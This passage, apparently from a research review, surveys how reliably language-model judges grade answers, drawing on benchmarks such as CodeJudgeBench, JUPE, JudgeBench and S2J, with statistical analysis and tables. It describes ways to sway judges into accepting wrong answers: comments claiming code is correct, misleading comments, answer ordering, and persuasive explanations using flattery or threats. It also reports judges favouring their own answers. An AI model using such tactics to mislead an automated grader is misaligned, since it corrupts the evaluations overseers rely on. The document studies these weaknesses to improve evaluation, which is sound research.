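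The team also tried asking Gemini to write test cases and assess the program against them. This cut the damage misleading comments did to correct programs from 11 points to 3. But the "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points and of incorrect ones by 7. Accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from about 72% to 67%, a larger drop than some of the biases caused. Different instructions might have worked better, since *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for software engineering, notes that their decisions depend on the prompt as well as on the model and the task.

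### Comparing two programs

Moon and colleagues showed judges one program at a time. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to three kinds of task: writing code, repairing code, and writing unit tests, which check a program on a given input. In each pair for the first two tasks, one program passed all the tests and the other failed at least one.

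Reversing the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B, a judge trained to reason, leaned towards the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct answer first in code writing but second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the least position bias. For the conference version of the benchmark, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added tests with changed variable names and misleading comments, and found all 26 models sensitive to them. Moon and colleagues' results therefore aren't limited to judging one program at a time.

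Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the code. When twelve judges saw only the code, they averaged 79% on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues think coding style or formatting may be partly responsible. However, each model's set contains only problems it solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the sets from better coding models probably have harder problems and subtler bugs. Still, harder problems alone wouldn't explain why judges had different strengths. QwQ-32B, for instance, was comparatively good on Claude's code, and RM-R1-32B on Gemini's.

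Removing the original comments from the code lowered the judges' average accuracy slightly, from 70.3% to 69.3%. Showing them the full reply, including any prose around the code, raised it to 71.4%. This seems to contradict the experiments with added comments, but real comments usually describe the code they accompany, which helps a judge follow it. Both programs in a comparison also come with whatever comments their author wrote, so neither has an advantage merely because it has comments.

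### Adding an explanation to an answer

An explanation can sway a judge more than a comment can, because it gives reasons. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions about images in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Their benchmark, JUPE, uses medical scans, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, and rated the answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct". The researchers counted the first two ratings as rejection and the other two as acceptance.

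The answer was the same in all four conditions, and only the accompanying text changed. The first condition had no explanation. In the second, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a plain justification after answering. The third used its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote together with the answer. In the fourth, it rewrote that reasoning with each of 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts. Explanations were 80–100 words long. In a typical one, about a chart of national incomes, the model follows the lines to their right-hand ends, places Pakistan lowest and Ethiopia just above it, and concludes that Ethiopia is second from the bottom.

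One control was generic text about carefully considering the "key visual elements", which would fit any question. The other was the reasoning for a different question from the same field.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
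| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning for another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

When wrong answers came with an ordinary explanation, judges' rejection rate fell by about 13 points, and deliberate persuasion was no more effective. Three models rated how much rhetoric each persuasion technique added, and these ratings did not correlate with how much the technique lowered the rejection rate. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered it by 15 points, and packing in information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.

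Explanations reversed even some firm verdicts. A judge called some wrong answers "definitely incorrect" when they had no explanation. It accepted 36–39% of those answers when they came with an explanation, and 10% when they came with the generic text.

Yet overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because explanations also made the judges less likely to reject right answers. With chain-of-thought explanations, the average judge rejected about 27 of the 96 wrong answers, down from 41, but accepted 74 of the 84 right ones, up from 64.

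### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, measures discrimination and the acceptance threshold separately, whereas accuracy combines them. Suppose the judge forms an impression of how well supported each answer is. Right answers seem better supported than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts an answer if its apparent support exceeds a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups' averages, and the acceptance threshold is measured from the midpoint between those averages.

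If support follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the rejection rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

$$\text{discrimination}=z(R_{\text{wrong}})-z(R_{\text{right}})$$

$$\text{threshold}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_{\text{wrong}})+z(R_{\text{right}})\right]$$

$R_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, and $R_{\text{right}}$ is the share of right answers it rejects. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge that rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a discrimination of 0. A negative threshold means the judge leans towards accepting answers.

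Without explanations, the mean rates are 42.4% and 23.3%, and their $z$ values are −0.19 and −0.73. Discrimination is the difference between the $z$ values, −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54, and the threshold is half their sum, −0.92 / 2 = −0.46. With chain-of-thought explanations, the rates are 28.6% and 11.7%, and the $z$ values are −0.57 and −1.19. This gives a discrimination of about 0.62 and a threshold of −0.88. The threshold has dropped by 0.42, while discrimination has hardly changed.

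Cai and colleagues do the calculation for each judge separately and then average the results, which is more accurate because $z$ isn't linear. They get almost the same result, with the threshold falling by 0.45 and discrimination rising by 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the change in discrimination is −0.10 to 0.31, so explanations may have helped the judges a little or not at all.

The effect has been described as the judge lowering its bar. The numbers would be the same if the bar stayed where it was and an explanation made every answer, right or wrong, look better supported by the same amount. The formulas can't be used to separate the two cases, because they depend only on the distance between the answers and the bar.

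The same calculation works for the Python results above, where judges also accepted or rejected one answer at a time.

| Judge and change | Threshold, before and after | Discrimination, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, "correct code" | 0.50 → −0.38 | 0.95 → 1.17 |
| GPT-4o, misleading comments | −0.34 → 0.33 | 1.36 → 1.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random names | 0.25 → −0.06 | 1.23 → 1.11 |

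In all three cases, the comments and names mainly changed how readily the judge accepted any program. They had less effect on its ability to tell working programs from faulty ones.

### Why the content of the explanation matters

The two controls in JUPE suggest that judges don't simply trust any answer that comes with a paragraph of text. Generic text raised the threshold slightly, by 0.08, and reasoning written for another question raised it by 0.95. With the mismatched reasoning, the judges rejected three quarters of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones. They evidently detected the mismatch and penalized the answer for it.

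Judges therefore read explanations at least closely enough to see whether they support the answer, but many fail to check the supporting claims against the image. They do use the image, since replacing it with a blank one reduced discrimination in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

A judge can be misled even about questions it can answer. The researchers took 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to them. The judges rejected 84% of these answers when they came without explanations and 77% when they came with persuasive ones. The drop is smaller than on the harder questions, but it occurred in 11 of the 14 judges, including one that had answered every question correctly.

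### Large differences between judges

Few of the judges had a drop close to the 13-point average. The eight open models rejected 46% of wrong answers when they came with no explanation and 25% when they came with a plain one. The six proprietary models' average barely changed, from 37% to 36%, because four of them got worse and two got better.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two, rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 63.5–67.7% with one, depending on the type of explanation. Its threshold rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the added text was a plain justification, a chain of thought, a persuasive argument or generic filler, so the supporting content made no difference. Every judge ran with its built-in reasoning at the lowest available setting, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and none for the GPT models. A little extra reasoning may have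 contributed to Gemini 3.1 Pro's resistance, but the study didn't test that.

The other was GPT-5.6 Luna, which went from 28% to between 34% and 39%. Its threshold hardly changed, but its discrimination rose, even with generic text, so the extra text seems to have helped regardless of its content. Luna still accepted most wrong answers. On a separate set of 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, however, a plain explanation did lower Luna's rejection of wrong answers, from 75% to 71%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within two points of its original rate on those questions.

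### Warnings and stricter instructions

For ten of the judges, the team added a sentence to the instructions to see if it would counteract persuasive explanations. Before this change, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 24.4% of those that came with one.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
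| Be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Asking judges to be cautious worked best, but it recovered well under half of the loss and also made them reject more right answers. In the clearest case, Gemma 3 12B, the instruction raised the rejection of wrong answers from 26% to 49% and of right answers from 10% to 25%. The model's discrimination stayed at 0.64, so the instruction had only moved its threshold back, without making it better at finding errors. That can be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

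The effects of the other remedies varied widely by judge. Summarizing the explanation first raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection of wrong answers from 16% to 31%, but lowered Gemma 3 27B's from 29% to 20%. The poor result for working out an answer first may be weak evidence against the idea, because the prompt allowed the judge to output only a letter for its verdict. The judge therefore could not write down a solution, whereas GPT-4 could in the small MT-Bench test on mathematics.

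### From images to text

All the JUPE questions involve images. To check the claim that Ethiopia's line ends above Pakistan's, the judge has to look at the chart, because the explanation alone won't reveal a mistake. A written solution to a mathematics problem, however, often contains evidence that it is wrong, as the longer wrong answer to RM-Bench's question about $\tan(\arccos(x^2))$ did. An explanation could therefore do less harm in text, provided the judge follows the steps.

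JUPE may, however, understate how much explanations sway judges of written solutions, because it shows the answer and the explanation separately, while a solution in text usually runs the two together. For six open judges, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 14 points on a 100-point scale when shown separately, and by 20–23 points when merged with the answer into a single response.

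The threshold should shift for text too, since comments in code also shift it, but neither study shows how large the shift would be for a mathematical proof. The shift matters much more when a judge marks answers one at a time than when it compares two. If explanations make both answers in a pair look better supported by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, and so should the verdict. This may be why showing full replies did no harm on average in CodeJudgeBench. But if only the wrong answer comes with an explanation, only that answer looks better supported, and a judge that can barely tell the two apart will often choose it.

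## Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may depend on whether it can answer the question itself. Unless the candidate answer contains a visible mistake, a reference-free judge can only answer the question itself and compare the two answers. If its own answer is wrong, it will reject a right answer and may accept a wrong one that matches its own. If this argument is right, a judge's solving accuracy (how often it answers correctly when asked directly) limits how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones, even if style doesn't sway it.

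### The latent-solver model

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turned the argument into a formula. They call a reference-free judge a latent solver, because it solves the question implicitly in order to grade it. For a question with $k$ possible answers, one of them right, they make three assumptions:

1. The judge works out its own answer without being influenced by the one it is grading, and gets it right with probability $c$, its solving accuracy.
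2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to arrive at any of the $k-1$ wrong answers.
3. The judge gives the candidate a score of 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Discrimination here is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, with a tie counted as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, so the scale differs from that of the signal detection measure used for explained answers.

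A right answer scores 1 whenever the judge has solved the question, which has probability $c$. A wrong answer scores 1 only if the judge has made the same mistake, which has probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. When scores are only 0 or 1, discrimination equals one half plus half the difference between these two probabilities:

$$\text{discrimination}=\frac12+\frac12\left(c-\frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)=\frac12+\frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

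GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options per question, and the judge in the study, Claude Sonnet, solved 62.6% of them. Under the model, Sonnet should accept 62.6% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong ones, which is the 37.4% it did not solve divided among the three wrong options. That gives a discrimination of 0.751. On research mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet solved 26.7%, so it should accept 26.7% of right answers and 18.3% of wrong ones. Its discrimination there is 0.542, barely above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

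Discrimination exceeds 0.5 only if $c$ is greater than $1/k$, the accuracy of random guessing. For free-text answers, $k$ is so large that two independent wrong answers almost never match, and the formula becomes $(1+c)/2$.

There is some direct evidence that judges rely on their own answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade by them. The judges often didn't follow the new reference when it conflicted with their own knowledge.

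### Shared errors and mixed difficulty

Real judges should usually fall below the formula's value, so Chen and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. Random noise in the scores moves discrimination towards 0.5. Shared errors lower it further. If the judge makes the same mistake as the candidate on a share $\rho$ of wrong answers, then

$$\text{discrimination}=\tfrac12(1+c-\rho)$$

In the GPQA example, $\rho$ was 12.5%. If the judge instead shared 30% of the candidate's mistakes, discrimination would fall from 0.751 to 0.663. A judge that solved 40% of four-option questions would beat the 25% guessing rate, but if it also shared 40% of the candidate's mistakes, it would judge no better than chance. A solving accuracy above $1/k$ is therefore necessary in this model but not sufficient.

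The limit can fail in the other direction if the judge and the candidate make the same mistakes less often than they would by chance. That seems unlikely for most language models, since models trained on similar data tend to choose the same wrong option.

Mixing easy and hard questions, by contrast, makes a judge look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones correctly, and a test has equally many of each. A judge could accept every answer to an easy question and reject every answer to a hard one, without reading any of them. It would accept 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Its discrimination would be 0.9 with all the answers pooled, but only 0.5 if each right answer were compared only with wrong answers to the same question, which is the fairer test. JudgeBench avoids this problem because both answers in a pair address the same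 question.

### Tests of the limit

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a system that improves an AI agent by editing its written instructions. The system normally keeps an edit only if it raises the agent's score against an answer key, and the researchers wanted to know whether a judge could replace the key. They first had the judge score the agent's answers while the system still used the key to decide which edits to keep. The agent ran on Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model.

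| Questions | Judge | Solving accuracy | Predicted limit | Measured discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| GPQA | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

The mathematics and factual figures come from comparing answers to the same question. Pooling answers across questions would have raised Sonnet's figure on the factual questions from 0.735 to 0.855. The agent answered each GPQA question only once, so the GPQA figure has to be pooled.

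Haiku's result on GPQA exceeds the limit by 0.10. Chen and colleagues suggest that pooling inflated the result, or that reading the candidate's reasoning helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't solve alone. The second explanation could account for the whole excess only if Haiku reached the right answer on about 69% of questions while grading, compared with 54% when working alone. Pooling probably had a large effect here, because Haiku was grading answers from a Haiku agent, and much the same questions would be hard for both.

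The other four results are within the limit, but that test is easy to pass, since a judge can score below the limit for many reasons. The mathematics result is more informative because the model predicts that a judge with so little ability to solve the questions will score close to chance, and it did.

The researchers repeated the test with four judges from other developers. On mathematics, these judges solved 8–21% of the questions and had a discrimination of 0.31–0.57. On factual questions, they solved 33–80% and had a discrimination of 0.67–0.80. One of the four, DeepSeek-V4-flash, solved 73% of the GPQA questions and had a discrimination of 0.76 on them. On mathematics, its discrimination was 0.31 and it solved only 8% of the questions, often because it ran out of space before answering.

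Four of these twelve results also exceed the formula's limit. The two on factual questions exceed it by about 0.1, which pooling could explain, since it added 0.12–0.19 on such questions in the main analysis. Pooling can't easily explain the one on mathematics, where it had almost no effect. The evidence therefore supports the exact limit less well than the general pattern, which is that judges discriminate poorly where they can solve hardly any problems and usually better where they can solve them.

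The formula also needs a realistic estimate of solving accuracy. Sonnet scored 84.0% on GPQA if only the questions it finished are counted, but 62.6% if unfinished attempts count as failures. It solved 54.7% of a newer set of hard questions in the same subjects, which it was less likely to have seen in training. With the 84.0% figure, the predicted limit would have been 0.89 instead of 0.75.

### When judges decide which edits to keep

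In another small experiment, the system used the judge's scores to decide which edits to keep. The researchers compared this with using the answer key and with deciding at random. A false acceptance is an edit that the judge accepted even though it made the agent worse, and a false rejection is a useful edit that the judge rejected.

| Questions | What decides | Agent's final score | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
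|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | 90.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Judge with discrimination 0.735 | 82.5% | 0% | 44% |
| Factual | Judge with discrimination 0.620 | 84.2% | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Chance | 87.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge with discrimination 0.425 | 23.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Chance | 35.0% | 25% | 25% |

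The better judge on factual questions never accepted a harmful edit, but it rejected so many useful ones that the agent ended up no better than with random decisions. On mathematics, the judge did worse than chance in both runs. The experiment had only two or three runs per condition, so it can't establish the size of these effects, but it does give an example of a judge that cleared the threshold without helping the agent improve.

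### Judges that solve the question and still choose wrongly

If a judge were limited only by its ability to solve the question, it should grade correctly whenever it can solve it. Tan and colleagues checked this on JudgeBench by asking the judges to answer the questions directly. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of questions the model solved, then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

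| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that solving and judging are closely related, that mathematical errors are comparatively easy to spot, and that code is harder to evaluate than to write. The first two conclusions need care because solving and judging scores have different baselines. A judge choosing between two answers can be right by luck far more often than a model answering an open question. A judge that could solve a fraction $c$ of the questions, chose correctly on those, and guessed at random on the rest would score $(1+c)/2$ on average. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics, that is 69%, slightly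 more than the 64% it achieved. So the judges' higher scores in mathematics don't show that checking was easier than solving.

By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have judged 94% of the coding pairs correctly, but it managed 64%. Even with so few coding pairs, a 30-point gap is too large to be chance. Part of the reason may be that code breaks the third assumption of the latent-solver model. When the answer is a number, such as 0.5 bits, a judge that has worked it out can compare it with the number in each response. But many programs can solve the same coding problem, so a judge that has written a correct one can't reject another just because it looks different, and still has to work out what the other program does.

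But judges also misjudge answers to questions they can solve. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had twelve models solve questions on general knowledge, mathematics and science, and then judge pairs of responses to them. They define the solve-to-judge gap as the share of solved questions on which the model picks the wrong response. The gap ranged from 14% for a 32B model trained to reason about its verdicts to 37% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model. A judge that did not use its solution would have a gap of about 50%.

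In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y=3f(2x)+1$, and the task is to find a point on the graph of $y=f(x)$ and add its coordinates. Substituting gives $7=3f(8)+1$, so $f(8)=2$. The point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. The wrong answer halves the 4 instead of doubling it, which gives (2, 2) and a sum of 4. Qwen2.5-7B solved the problem correctly on its own, but as a judge it rejected the right answer and praised the wrong one for "appropriately adjusting the coordinates."

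Lucky guesses inflate some of these gaps. Qwen2.5-7B solved 32% of the GPQA questions, and guessing among four options would give 25%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, about seven in ten of the questions it "solved" were lucky guesses, so its 44.5% gap on GPQA is unsurprising. Luck can't explain much of its 33.7% gap in mathematics, where the answers are not multiple choice. The best model's gap in mathematics was 4.7%, so the failure is avoidable.

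Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well when asked to judge. Their training method, also called S2J, makes the judge write its own solution before the verdict. During reinforcement learning, the judge earns half a point each for a correct solution and a correct verdict. For tasks without a correct answer, a separate reward model assesses the judge's solution. The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-7B with each part of the reward.

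| Reward during training | Solve-to-judge gap | Accuracy on pairs with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Correct solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Correct verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse than before. It had to learn both to produce a solution and to use it in the verdict. Even with both rewards, it misjudged a fifth of the questions it could solve.

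### Accepting answers the judge would not have given

The latent-solver model also predicts that a judge should accept a correct answer if it has solved the question and reject it if it hasn't. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker link. They tested eleven judges that graded answers one at a time, and measured the correlation between solving a question correctly and judging an answer to it correctly, controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset that they report in detail, and below 0.5 in all 33.

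One reason is that the judges were too lenient. The share of answers they called correct was, on average, 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, depending on the judge. A lenient judge accepts most correct answers whether or not it can solve the problem, so its ability to solve the problem affects its verdicts mainly when the answer is wrong. Most of the judges did badly on wrong answers even when they had solved the question.

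When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. The judges behaved more like latent solvers. On college-level exam questions, the method improved judging only for models that solved more than about half of the questions. Weaker judges marked down correct answers that disagreed with their own wrong ones.

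So the model describes a judge that consistently uses what it knows, and ordinary judges often don't.

### When checking is easier than solving

One objection is that people can often check an answer they couldn't have found. For example, it takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check that answer. Chen and colleagues accept this. They limit their model to questions that have a single answer and that the judge grades without outside evidence or a detailed marking scheme. They list units, boundary conditions and single steps of a supplied proof as things a judge can check easily.

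Such checks can give a judge discrimination even when it can't solve the problem. Suppose a judge can't solve any of the questions but has a check that catches 40% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. It then scores a wrong answer below a right one 40% of the time and ties them otherwise, so its discrimination is 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. The requirement that $c$ exceed $1/k$ doesn't apply to this judge.

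A judge can check code by running it. The faulty prime-counting program from the experiment on comments prints 0, so a judge that runs it can reject it knowing only that 2 is prime. In the MT-Bench question about the price of books, GPT-4 only had to add its own subtotals correctly to see that the answer was wrong.

However, most of these checks can only show that an answer is wrong, and a plausible wrong answer may pass them all. The wrong answer to JudgeBench's question about a noisy channel has the right units, a correct formula and correct arithmetic, but it treats the limit on the output as a limit on the signal. To notice that, the judge has to work out what the limit applies to, which is the hard part of solving the problem. An answer that is only a multiple-choice letter gives the judge even less to check.

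*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) offers evidence for both sides. The researchers had a model insert one mistake, such as a reversed condition, into each of a set of answers to difficult technical requests. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the original and altered versions side by side, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of mistake. The two versions were almost identical, so the judge could tell where to look from the differences between them.

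They then asked models to repair the faulty answers, with and without feedback explaining the problem. They collected pairs of attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small model, in which only the attempt with feedback had fixed the mistake, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge them. Gemini picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same mistake without feedback, and 72.2% when it couldn't, which is still well above chance. The comparison is imperfect because mistakes that a model can't repair are probably harder for any judge to recognize.

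The advantage of checking was smaller when the writer was nearly as capable as the judge. As the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the repaired answer in 80.9% of Qwen3-8B's pairs but only 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The mistakes left in Gemini 3 Flash's pairs were ones that a strong model had failed to fix by itself, and the stronger judge often missed them too.

### When the judge wrote one of the answers

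Shared errors are most likely when a judge grades its own work. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own answers self-preference, and they often treat it as a bias. Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answers may be better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the latent-solver model, separated the two using questions with known answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Solving accuracy correlated strongly with judging accuracy, at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in code. Part of this correlation is automatic. When exactly one of two answers is right, it usually comes from the better solver, so a strong model would get a high judging score even if it always voted for itself.

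When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest solver, still preferred its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% in factual knowledge, compared with 55% and 52% across all comparisons. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but tended to prefer them more often when judging. Writing out reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

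The latent-solver model suggests that a judge may favour its own wrong answer because it has little basis for recognizing the right one, rather than because it prefers its own writing. It would then have the same trouble whoever wrote the wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the substitute just as much, self-preference can't be the cause.

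When four earlier studies were rerun with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. In mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 28% of its vote, 2 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception. It gave its own wrong answers 54%, and 20 points of that remained after the control, although this result rests on only 20 questions. The larger Qwen models also still clearly favored their own answers on factual questions.

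The overall result held when the researchers used only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so the remaining 10% is hard to explain as mere agreement with the judge's conclusion. Some of it may come from a preference for familiar wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's poor performance on JudgeBench pairs it had written can be explained without such a preference, because both answers in each pair were its own.

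Recent judges still rate their own answers generously when no answer key is available. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports self-preference in every judge it tested on medical questions. Two Qwen judges gave the weakest answers but ranked them higher than outside judges did. Claude Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first, and it barely inflated its own scores.

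A developer can correct for such biases by having experts label a small sample of answers and using those labels to adjust a large number of AI verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of expert labels needed to less than half of what the developer would need without a judge.

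## What changes when the judge reasons before deciding

A judge often misses errors in answers to questions it can solve, because it either doesn't work out the solution or doesn't use it when deciding. A reasoning judge writes out its working at length before giving a verdict, which gives it a chance to do both. This has led to large gains on questions with an answer key. Judges remain much weaker on questions without one, and even a correct verdict can come with a poor analysis.

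### How a reasoning judge works

Any judge can write a short explanation if asked, as GPT-4o did with the fuller JudgeBench prompt. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, have extra training in working through a problem before they answer. As judges, they may solve the question themselves, check each answer's steps, compare the answers and recheck doubtful points before deciding.

Developers can also train a model specifically to reason about verdicts. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in two stages with an 8B Qwen3 model. The model first learned to imitate 9,000 written analyses, then practiced on 21,000 response pairs with feedback only on whether its verdict was right.

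In the practice stage, the judge writes several analyses of the same pair, and each earns a reward $r_i$ for its verdict. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$\text{advantage}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes analyses with a positive advantage more likely and analyses with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the judge writes eight analyses, six of which reach the right verdict, and the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right analysis gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the pair contributes nothing to training.

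Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of structuring the analysis. In one, the judge weighs many criteria, which they collected by merging several independent analyses. In the other, the judge solves the question first, then uses its solution to judge the answers on at most three criteria. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks before and after the practice stage.

| Analysis the judge learned to write | Questions of preference | Questions of correctness |
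|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 → 68.9 | 72.2 → 76.4 |
| Many criteria | 69.3 → 71.0 | 70.2 → 71.5 |
| Solution first | 65.9 → 71.0 | 72.8 → 77.7 |
| Many criteria for preference, solution first for correctness | 70.0 → 72.6 | 73.5 → 78.7 |

On questions of correctness, the judge that weighed many criteria scored six points lower than the one that solved the question first, and five points lower than the one with no set structure. This is probably because, with a long list of criteria, minor merits can outweigh the one mistake that should decide the verdict.

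### Gains on questions with an answer key

Tan and colleagues ran several reasoning models on JudgeBench with the same prompt they used for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for reasoning effort.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
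| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The three o3-mini results are the best evidence that reasoning itself helps, because they differ only in reasoning effort. Raising it from low to high added 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but less than 5 on knowledge and mathematics.

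Between GPT-4o and o3-mini at high effort, the mathematics score rose the least, by 12.5 points, but it had less room to improve, and the gain halved the number of failures. The knowledge score rose 17 points, yet two thirds of the failures remained. Longer reasoning probably helps a judge trace a program or a chain of deductions, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

These scores are now out of date. In spring 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each matched about 96% of JudgeBench's labels. Roughly 2% of verdicts changed when the order of the responses changed. Adjusting for this gives a score of about 95% under the benchmark's original rule, which means each judge gets fewer than 20 of the 350 pairs wrong. In some of those pairs, the answer labeled correct may have been a lucky guess. JudgeBench can still identify weak judges, but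 it can do little to distinguish the best ones from each other.

Both models achieved this with extended reasoning off or minimal. A judge that gets better at solving problems may therefore need less reasoning to reach the same verdict.

Reasoning can make up for a large difference in model size. On CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues found that an 8B reasoning model could beat judges of up to 70B that had not been trained to reason.

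Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They gave small Qwen3 models the same prompts with reasoning turned on and off. They also tried other ways to help the non-reasoning mode. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy on RewardBench and the computation used relative to the plain non-reasoning judge.

| Setting | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
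|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| No reasoning, seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
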